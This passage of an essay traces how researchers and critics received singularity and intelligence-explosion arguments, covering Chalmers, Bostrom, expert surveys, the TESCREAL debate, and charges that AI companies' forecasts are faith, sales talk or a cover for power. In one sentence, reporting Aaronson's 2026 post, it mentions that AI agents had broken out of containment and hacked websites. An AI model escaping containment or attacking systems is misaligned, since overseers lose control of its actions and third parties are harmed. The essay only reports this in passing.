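2. If so, AI that surpasses every human will follow soon after.
3. If so, AI as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse will follow soon after.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds unless a "defeater" prevents it, such as a disaster, a deliberate ban or a lack of interest in continuing, which was Boyden's objection. The third step needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step, human-level AI. He said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, and put its chance before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The journal later printed 26 responses, which Chalmers (2012) answered,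 so philosophers, at least, were neglecting the subject less.

### Dropping the word

Meanwhile, people who accepted Good's argument were giving up the word "singularity". In January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute said it had just sold its annual Singularity Summit to Singularity University and had agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations, so the change was not necessarily a retreat from an embarrassing name.

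Bostrom's choice is better evidence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to Elon Musk and Bill Gates, he explained that "singularity" had too many meanings and had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He wrote about an intelligence explosion and a takeoff instead, and replaced the curves with a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

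Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, and hyperbolically if recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. This argument does not rely on Moore's law or the history of technology.

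In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher, who teaches government at Georgetown University, and his student John Severini divide the AI debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics". They trace transformationalist thinking back to Vinge and Kurzweil, and argue that later writers dropped the singularity movement's language because it sounded mystical but kept its assumptions. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything". Mustafa Suleyman, now head of AI at Microsoft, kept his distance from the singularitarians in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but Fisher and Severini read him as treating exponential growth as beyond doubt.

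Fisher and Severini question the evidence behind Bostrom's forecasts. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's methods for predicting when AI would arrive and relied on expert surveys, particularly one he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller and reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Only 31 per cent of the people approached replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents had attended conferences that the survey's creators organised. Fisher and Severini therefore suspect that singularitarian thinking entered Bostrom's forecasts through his respondents.

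Müller and Bostrom's survey allows a partial check on how much the choice of respondents affected the results, because they also questioned the hundred most-cited authors in AI, 29 of whom replied. This group's median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, only a decade later than the median for all 170 respondents. The choice of respondents mattered more for takeoff, where the median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI was 75 per cent for the whole sample and 50 per cent for the most-cited authors.

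Fisher and Severini are right about Altman and Suleyman, whose argument from general exponential progress is recognisably Kurzweil's. Their claim fits Bostrom less well. A biased survey could make his dates too early, but his equation draws more on I. J. Good than on Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini also fairly point out that sceptics such as Modis rely on equally untestable views of history.

### Mars, a poll and seven sins

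By 2015 Bostrom's book and warnings from Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had made superintelligence front-page news, and reporters were asking AI researchers about it. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that March that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. It might be a problem in hundreds of years, but nobody had landed there yet. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, later compared the work on AI to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. Unlike Ng, who was talking about a distant possibility, Russell was talking about the declared aim of a field that was spending billions of dollars on it.

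In September 2016 Etzioni published a poll in *MIT Technology Review* under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". AAAI had sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for distinguished work, and 80 replied. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, using Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

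| Answer | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows and reported that 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied six weeks later. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat, so the survey did not support his headline. Bostrom had never said that superintelligence was imminent. Someone who held the median view in Bostrom's own survey, with human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence some years later, would also have ticked "more than 25 years".

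In the poll, a quarter of these eminent researchers rejected the possibility outright. One fellow, whom Etzioni quoted anonymously, called Bostrom a professional scaremonger.

Brooks, who in 2007 had expected the singularity to be a "period, not an event," published "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI" in September 2017. He criticized the assumption that past growth will continue. The storage of a $400 iPod had doubled roughly every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007, and ten more doublings would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPhone that year had 256, because nobody needed more in a pocket. He also criticized what he called magic. People imagine a future machine so unlike today's that they can credit it with any power, and then no objection can count against it. Brooks called this a faith-based argument rather than a scientific one. This is the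 most useful form of the religious comparison because it identifies a specific fault that readers can look for. Yudkowsky made this mistake in 1996, when he dismissed every objection as the product of a merely human mind, but Chalmers's three-step argument avoids it.

François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular machine learning library Keras, attacked the feedback loop itself in November 2017, in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". His case rested on two observations:

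- Intelligence depends on its setting. A child who grows up without other people never learns to speak, and people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptionally powerful effects on the world. Most human ability resides in books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little. No single human has ever designed anything more intelligent than a human.
- Self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces better tools for doing science, yet an exponentially growing number of scientists produces roughly steady progress, because each discovery is harder than the last.

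In a reply that December, Yudkowsky argued that a better brain can have enormous effects, since human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' but produced civilisation in the same world. He also thought science was a poor model for a mind that rewrites itself, because scientific discoveries have hardly improved scientists' own brains.

Bloom and his colleagues later made Chollet's point about science with data, and it became the central question in the debate. His point about lone brains has held up badly, because companies run many copies of a model. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs. Chollet argued that civilisations rather than individuals design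 better minds, and a population that size is closer to a civilisation than to an individual.

### What researchers answered in private

AI researchers appear more divided over takeoff in anonymous surveys from the same period than in these public statements, which suggest a field almost united against it. In *When Is the Singularity?*, a *New York Times* article, Markoff (2016) wrote that "a vast majority" of AI researchers were sceptical.

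*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Respondents judged how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. The argument, worded without the term "singularity", was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster.

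| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Only months after Markoff's article, half the respondents gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being correct. When the group repeated the question in 2022 and 2023, the share was 54 per cent and then 53 per cent.

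The surveys are compatible with Etzioni's poll, because someone can accept that machines doing nearly all research would speed progress tenfold and still think such machines are a century away. The median respondent in 2016 put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology at 20 per cent within two years of human-level AI and 80 per cent within thirty, and these medians barely changed in the later rounds. Most researchers expected a takeoff, though a slower one than Vinge had expected.

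ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views about when machines would match them, while barely changing their views about what would follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, that date had moved by one year.

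About one in five of the researchers contacted answered the 2016 survey, and about one in seven answered the 2023 survey. Researchers interested in the subject were probably more willing to reply, so the true share of sceptics may be higher.

### When the laboratories took it up

By 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing AI that does AI research, the condition in Grace's question, as one of the company's main aims. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

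The sample leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The interviewers approached 182 researchers, some found through papers on self-improvement and others through a training programme in AI safety. The differences between groups are more informative than the totals. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research and discussed it at work with their managers' encouragement. Academics more often expected major obstacles.

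Sceptics among the interviewees suggested that companies have a reason to exaggerate to investors, and that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. One researcher with experience inside a laboratory gave another explanation, that people there had watched earlier objections fail one after another. All three explanations are probably true, so it is hard to treat either group as the neutral experts.

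By 2026 the companies had more evidence to present. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

Chan and colleagues also take up Chollet's question of whether research gets harder faster than the researchers improve, using the same ratio as Davidson and Houlden. Their estimates for three branches of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, and any ratio above one means the researchers improve faster. If the ratio stayed there and nothing else held progress back, full automation would make AI progress ten times faster within about eighteen months. They call the evidence limited, however, and if experiments need computing power in proportion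 to the size of the leading models, the available data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion.

Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, who were both at Asilomar in 2009, are among the paper's 22 authors, along with Pachocki and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The 2009 panel advised reassuring the public that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, whereas the 2026 paper urges governments to prepare for one. Other panellists may think differently, but Horvitz's change of position is striking because he commissioned the original study. The economics writer Noah Smith, who doubts that self-improvement is the right thing to argue about, reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every conversation about AI safety in San Francisco centred on it.

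By September 2026, Aaronson had changed his mind completely. In a post that month, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he recalled that twenty years earlier, sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million reward. Both had now happened. An OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, by building on two human mathematicians' approach. In 2023, Grace's respondents had given AI an even chance of solving problems of that kind within 27 years.

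Aaronson wrote that the singularity "has already started" and was "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still had to unload his own dishwasher. He conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the century's greatest challenge and that the movement resembled an apocalyptic religion, but he thought the resemblance no longer mattered. He compared believing in powerful AI after Navier–Stokes to accepting Jesus after he has returned on a cloud, because the evidence was now in the news.

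Three weeks later OpenAI released 372 more mathematical results, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described how they affected him and his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz. One result proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She could not read the paper without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". Other results answered Aaronson's own questions. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer with the right stored information could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. The answer was yes, though most experts had expected no.

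In 2008 he doubted that future minds could be beyond human understanding, since any computer can imitate any other if it runs for long enough. The proofs do not quite refute him, because Moshkovitz was already analyzing one and he expected a race to understand the rest. But people who can follow a discovery only afterwards, slowly and with a machine's help, are in much the position Vinge predicted.

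But these results are weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, which requires discoveries that speed up AI research itself. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, and he did not expect anyone to deploy the new method for Fourier transforms, a calculation that computers perform constantly, because the gain is so small. Mathematics, like METR's tasks, also suits AI unusually well because a machine can check the answers. Aaronson's own conclusion was that mathematicians should press AI companies to pace their progress and prevent a catastrophe.

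### Did the reputation cause the distrust?

Some researchers judged the idea by the people associated with it. Selman's panel noticed that the warnings came from outsiders and found them over-hyped. In Futurism's *How Far off Is the Singularity?*, the French roboticist Raja Chatila criticised Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, added that computing power is not intelligence, and concluded that the singularity was "a matter of belief, not science". He did not mention the possibility that AI might improve AI. Markoff's article also substitutes hardware growth for that possibility. It begins with the intelligence explosion, asserts that the idea depends on Moore's law, and treats the slowing of Moore's law as evidence against it. Because Kurzweil was famous, people who were asked about Good's argument argued against Kurzweil's curve instead.

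A few critics defended judging an idea by its believers. In *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk published on Idle Words in 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski answered Bostrom's premises one by one, then asked what kind of person you become by believing them. One of his headings was "Religion 2.0". He was not an AI researcher, but the attitude in his title also appears in the interviews.

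The most direct testimony comes from interviews by Field and colleagues. One interviewee said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said academics feel they cannot discuss it for fear of losing funding. A researcher at a leading company liked the term "singularity", "though it is mocked". These remarks show that a stigma existed in 2025, after most of the field's leaders had changed their vocabulary. But they come from a handful of people and describe what academics feel able to say more than what they believe.

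The field's history of failed promises explains at least as much of the distrust as the religious tone of singularity claims. AI has been through several "winters", when funding collapsed after extravagant promises. Markoff recalled that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Pentagon in the early 1960s that a machine with human abilities would take a decade to build. A professor in Field's study described scepticism as part of academic culture, and the interviewers linked it to decades of unfulfilled promises. Pierre Barreau, who runs a company that makes music with AI, told Futurism that too much hype could bring another winter. Researchers who remembered the last winter had a reason to disown Kurzweil whether or not his forecasts sounded religious, because the public would blame the whole field if he was wrong.

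Technical objections were also more common than social ones. Sixteen of Field's 25 interviews include technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of computing power. The timing supports a technical explanation too. Selman attributed the change of mood around 2014 mainly to machines beginning to see and hear after fifty years of attempts, and noted that many researchers had given up on neural networks before the networks succeeded. Scepticism was a reasonable conclusion to draw from what AI could do in 2009.

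Ignorance also played a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that the least concerned tended to know the least about them. Stigma may have contributed, because few people study a subject their colleagues laugh at. The experts may also have been busy with their own work, as Aaronson was in 2008.

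The singularity's reputation probably kept researchers quiet more than it shaped their opinions. Half of Grace's anonymous respondents in 2016 gave the takeoff argument at least an even chance of being right, while the field's spokesmen compared concern about it to worrying about Mars. The reputation also delayed research on the argument. Some of the Asilomar panel asked for technical work in 2009, and Chalmers asked academics to examine the argument in 2010, but economists and AI researchers measured the crucial quantity, the returns to research effort, only after AI companies had begun to automate research.

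Comparing countries would help to show how much the joke about the Rapture contributed to researchers' scepticism. If scepticism is as strong in places where few people know the joke, the joke cannot explain much of it. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there also think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and attributed this to companies that care about applications, but one professor's impression cannot establish how common that view is. An experiment could also help by giving two random groups of researchers the same argument and calling it a singularity for only one group. Wording can change answers a great deal. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every "task" and 2116 for machines that could do every "occupation".

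## The charge of religion against AI companies since 2023

In a 2023 conversation that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru recalled that a decade earlier, people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe and AI researchers could avoid them. Many in the field, she said, laughed when Elon Musk compared AI to the devil. By 2023, people who talked about superintelligence were funding much of the field's work. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, whose stated aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI).

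Horgan had mocked Ray Kurzweil, who sold books, courses and health supplements. The people criticized since 2023 controlled some of the most valuable companies in the world, so critics now asked how these people benefited from their belief. The critics made three different charges, often in the same paragraph.

| Charge | What the critic alleges | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Company leaders expect superintelligence out of faith, and they are wrong | AI that does what they forecast |
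| Sales talk | They exaggerate to raise money | Private statements that match public ones, or people who lose money by speaking |
| Cover for power | Talk of saving humanity lets a few people decide for everyone | Companies accepting outside control that they could have avoided |

The charges of false belief and sales talk conflict, since nobody can be both deluded and lying about the same thing. But a company can employ some people who are deluded and others who are lying, and a sincere believer may still exaggerate. The charge about power is compatible with either of the others, and would be more serious if superintelligence were coming.

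### The TESCREAL bundle

Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and then founded her own research institute. In April 2024, she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the online journal *First Monday* that traced companies' desire to build AGI to seven overlapping movements, which they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres had spent years in one of these movements.

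Transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism appeared early in the reception of singularity claims. Cosmists also hope to spread minds through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists, the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who might live in the far future.

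The historical argument starts with early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Some began to imagine replacing humanity with something better, and Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, was an early transhumanist. Genetic engineering then offered a way to change people without selective breeding. In the late 1980s the Extropians took up the hope of improving on humanity, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were on their mailing list, brought it into later movements. Ben Goertzel, another former Extropian, popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" with a 2007 book. Rich sympathisers funded the first AGI companies.

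*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes that the old prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, producing systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that the language of "safety" helps companies evade accountability.

The last links in this chain are the best supported. The founders of DeepMind, now part of Google, met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Summit of 2010. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when the subject was barely respectable, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky regards that decision as a disaster, so neither man had an obvious reason to invent his role in it. Gebru and Torres are right that the singularity movement helped create the industry.

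The links to eugenics deserve more caution, because Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed statistical regression, and nobody rejects regression for that reason. Statements by current members of the movement are better evidence. Torres found a 1990s email in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and Bostrom later apologised for a slur in it without withdrawing the claim. He had also listed, among the threats to humanity's future, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. These statements are a good reason to examine how people with such views would use power over AI, but they do not affect how soon AGI will arrive.

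Torres made the religious comparison explicit in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig before the paper. Torres wrote that twentieth-century atheists, lacking the hope that religion gives, invented a heaven that people would build for themselves. In this comparison, freezing the dead for later revival corresponds to resurrection, and AGI to a god, or to a demon if the project goes wrong. Much of this resembles Geraci's account of Moravec and Kurzweil, but Torres added the claim that these beliefs, alongside the wish for profit, drive the race to build AGI.

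The paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on history. Engineers test a bridge against a specified load, but nobody can specify what a system meant to do everything should do, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres prefer systems with defined tasks. The objection still has force, because the many tests companies now run on each model reveal little about uses that nobody thought to test.

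### Is it one ideology?

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym is useful to outsiders, who can notice assumptions that opponents within the group share. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it would cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not special and that the future will soon get very strange. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about elections.

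Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other planets. Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the movements, and names Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman among the examples. Yudkowsky wants to shut AI laboratories down, while Musk and Altman run them, so the label predicts very little about what the people it covers will do. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

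Torres also argues that the movement is dangerous, because people who expect a paradise of trillions of people can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. Torres's main example is Yudkowsky's view that governments should be ready to bomb data centres in countries that build forbidden AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce an international treaty, and that governments have weighed nuclear risks against other dangers since 1945. Like Yudkowsky, Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without some threat of force.

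In Brennan's view, the two sides differ mainly about facts. People who worry about AI usually do so because they think the danger is likely and a few decades away at most, not because they see a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions of lives. Anyone who agreed with them would worry for the sake of people already alive. This seems true of most people who worry about AI, though some longtermist philosophers do argue from tiny probabilities, and Brennan admits that their followers have no clear rule for when to stop.

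*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' genealogical method to their own charge of millenarianism. It traces the charge to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the Christian doctrine of a coming golden age. If that ancestry is real, it refutes Torres's view as much as descent from Huxley refutes Altman's.

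The most literal parallel with religion is the weakest evidence about AI companies. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko imagined a future AI that would torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* calls this "AI hell" and reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it. The episode is evidence about the mood of one web forum, but nobody has shown that it influenced any investors.

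### Becker and the evidence for belief

Adam Becker, a science writer trained as an astrophysicist, re-examines Kurzweil's curves in "Machines of Loving Grace," a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, his 2025 book about the futures that technology billionaires want. He does not think Kurzweil is crazy or stupid. In early 2020, Becker himself doubted a graph predicting hundreds of thousands of American Covid cases by the end of March because it seemed so unlikely, but the prediction proved correct.

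Becker's main argument is against the milestone charts meant to show history speeding up. People remember the past logarithmically, with many events from the last century and few from the distant past. A list with one event from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from ten has gaps of 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. This looks like steady acceleration, but the pattern comes entirely from choosing one event for each power of ten. A list made the same way in 1500 would have shown the same pattern. Becker adds that Kurzweil's list lacks gunpowder, Newton's physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the curve.

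Modis had suspected the same flaw in his own data, and it is a strong reason to ignore such charts. It doesn't affect the graph of computing power per dollar, because nobody had to judge which calculations were important. Becker objects to that graph for a different reason. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at Berkeley and an Intel board member, told him that the cost per transistor had risen in the latest generations of chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that calculations per dollar on graphics chips had been doubling about every two and a half years, while Kurzweil's plan needed a doubling roughly every nine months.

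AI companies made up the difference by spending more, which complicates the charge of false belief. James O'Sullivan complains in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025) that the prophecy fulfils itself, because money flows to the predicted future and alternatives get too little. This criticism is fair if better uses of AI lost funding. But a forecast that comes true because people paid for it has still come true, and a critic who says that the machines are being built because people believe in them can hardly also say that they will not arrive.

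Older forecasts support scepticism about timing. According to Becker, Good expected the intelligence explosion to begin by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million. O'Sullivan observes that since the middle of the last century, forecasters have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is near enough to attract investment but too far off for anyone to be held to account. Armstrong and Sotala had found in 2012 that predictions clustered in much the same way. By the time O'Sullivan wrote, though, several company leaders were giving dates within a few years, soon enough for them to be proved wrong in public.

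Becker thinks the singularity is appealing because it would turn every political dispute over how people should live into a programming problem for a sufficiently powerful computer. His argument explains why an engineer might want the forecast to be true, and it remains a sound objection to the promise of utopia however capable the machines become.

### Sales talk and the Coxon resignation

The idea that AGI is a sales pitch has an obvious basis. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s as a goal and later made it central to their marketing. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, also cites Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, who has written of a data centre full of geniuses. The New Republic makes the charge in a headline, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God*.

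Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, begins with SpaceX's public offering in June, which briefly made Elon Musk the first trillionaire. She writes that a major part of the company's pitch to investors was the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close. She calls this typical Silicon Valley hype, but thinks the people behind it believe it. She saw no point in debating such ideas until 2025, but changed her mind because "the kooks are now in power".

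She overstates the belief when she says that believers expect sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and a machine could meet that definition without being conscious or godlike. Musk's forecast, which she quotes, is extravagant but gives a deadline, predicting that AI will be "smarter than all of humanity collectively" within five years.

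Sincerity became a public question on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives toned this down for the press and sounded more frightened in private.

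Rebecca Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, quotes his assurance that "This is not a marketing stunt" and reports that some people suspected one anyway. She suggests that doom might sell because destructive power is still power, and power excites people. She takes the suspicion as a measure of how little the public trusts anyone in the industry. She also reports climate campaigners' complaint that AI companies are already harming the planet by burning gas for their data centres, whatever their machines do later.

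Coxon's letter is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, since a company would not ordinarily advertise its product's power through a former employee who called the company reckless. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

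The founders' private emails are more mixed. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. Musk was rich and known to fear AI, and Altman wanted his support, so the email was a kind of pitch. An email from September 2017 is better evidence that the founders' fears were sincere, because people do not usually risk their largest source of money over a danger they have made up. In it, Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk that he and Greg Brockman feared a structure that would let Musk become a dictator through AGI. Musk, their most important donor, answered that he would stop funding them.

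Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that outsiders often treated AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy while the companies' scientists pursued it as "an entirely serious goal", as Fisher and Severini report. On this evidence, many insiders are sincere. Their sincerity does not make them right, for the reason Horgan gave about accomplished Catholics, or settle who should be trusted. Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, responded to Coxon's resignation with a history of the rationalist movement, including its salvation stories and abusive experiments, and argued that this record matters now that the movement's alumni are asking for public trust. The record does matter to anyone deciding whether to put them in charge, but Coxon's statements about what two companies were doing can be checked without it.

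AI's results bear more directly on the charge of empty hype. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Investors may still have paid too much, and a company may still overstate what its next model will do, but it has become very hard to defend the claim that the hype has little substance. The proof, like the results that astonished Aaronson, is nevertheless weak evidence of a takeoff.

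### Cover for power

O'Sullivan's essay is the fullest statement of the charge about power. He argues that forecasts of superintelligence work mainly as "a strategy for power" and only secondarily as warnings. By warning of catastrophe, he says, executives make themselves the indispensable guardians against it, a role that requires enormous capital and little interference. Investors keep the gains if the machines succeed, while the public is left with the data centres and power stations if they fail. The discussion leaves out warehouse workers timed by algorithms and moderators who watch violent videos to train filters.

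O'Sullivan's best example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board, which existed to put humanity ahead of profit, dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. O'Sullivan concludes that "It was never about saving humanity; it was about profit." The episode shows that the company's safeguard failed when it mattered. It is weaker evidence about motives, since the directors who lost were trying to use the safeguard and the staff had shares and jobs to protect.

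The claim about regulation is weaker. O'Sullivan says that talk of catastrophe helps companies avoid regulation, but one of his examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which put its strongest requirements on the developers of the largest models. Andreessen made the opposite accusation that year, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote. He thought some executives were warning of doom because they wanted regulation, which would protect established companies from new competitors. Both men infer self-interest from the same warnings, but they assume the warnings have opposite effects. A company might want some rules and not others, but then a critic has to show which rules it lobbied for.

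O'Sullivan's claim that distant dangers crowd out present ones can be tested, at least for public opinion. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and they remained more worried about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments did not measure how governments and foundations use limited staff and money, where O'Sullivan's complaint is more plausible.

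The charge also fits some of the accused much better than others. Yudkowsky wants the laboratories closed, Torres wants a moratorium, and O'Sullivan wants developers to demonstrate that a system is safe before they release it. These demands are similar, and none suits a company raising money to build the next model. The charge is strongest against executives who say that AI might kill everyone but keep building it on the grounds that a rival would be worse.

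This argument does not require superintelligence to be a myth. Torres (2026) objects in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, a complaint that assumes the technology matters. O'Sullivan similarly writes that the real question is who decides which kinds of intelligence to build. His case for citizens' assemblies and public ownership of computing becomes more urgent if the machines are as powerful as their makers expect.

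### Altman takes the word back

Bostrom and others had dropped the word "singularity" to escape its associations. Altman revived it in January 2025 with a six-word story on social media, "near the singularity; unclear which side". His essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Two short sentences combine Vinge's metaphor with the vocabulary of the intelligence explosion. The rest of the essay is closer to Kurzweil. Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each wonder would quickly become routine. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He expected systems that could find novel insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do useful work in the real world to arrive in 2027.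 So far, the first forecast has come true only in mathematics.

Altman also wrote that progress is one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kelly had made this point against Kurzweil in 2006, and it applies equally to Altman. If the curve looks the same from everywhere, its shape cannot show that humanity passed an event horizon around 2025. The date happens to match an older prediction in Fisher and Severini's history. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and expected thought to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

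If the singularity is gentle, gradual and forecast year by year, it is no longer a point beyond which nobody can predict events. Reclaiming the word in this weaker sense makes it more respectable and makes the claim much harder to refute, since ordinary rapid progress would satisfy it.

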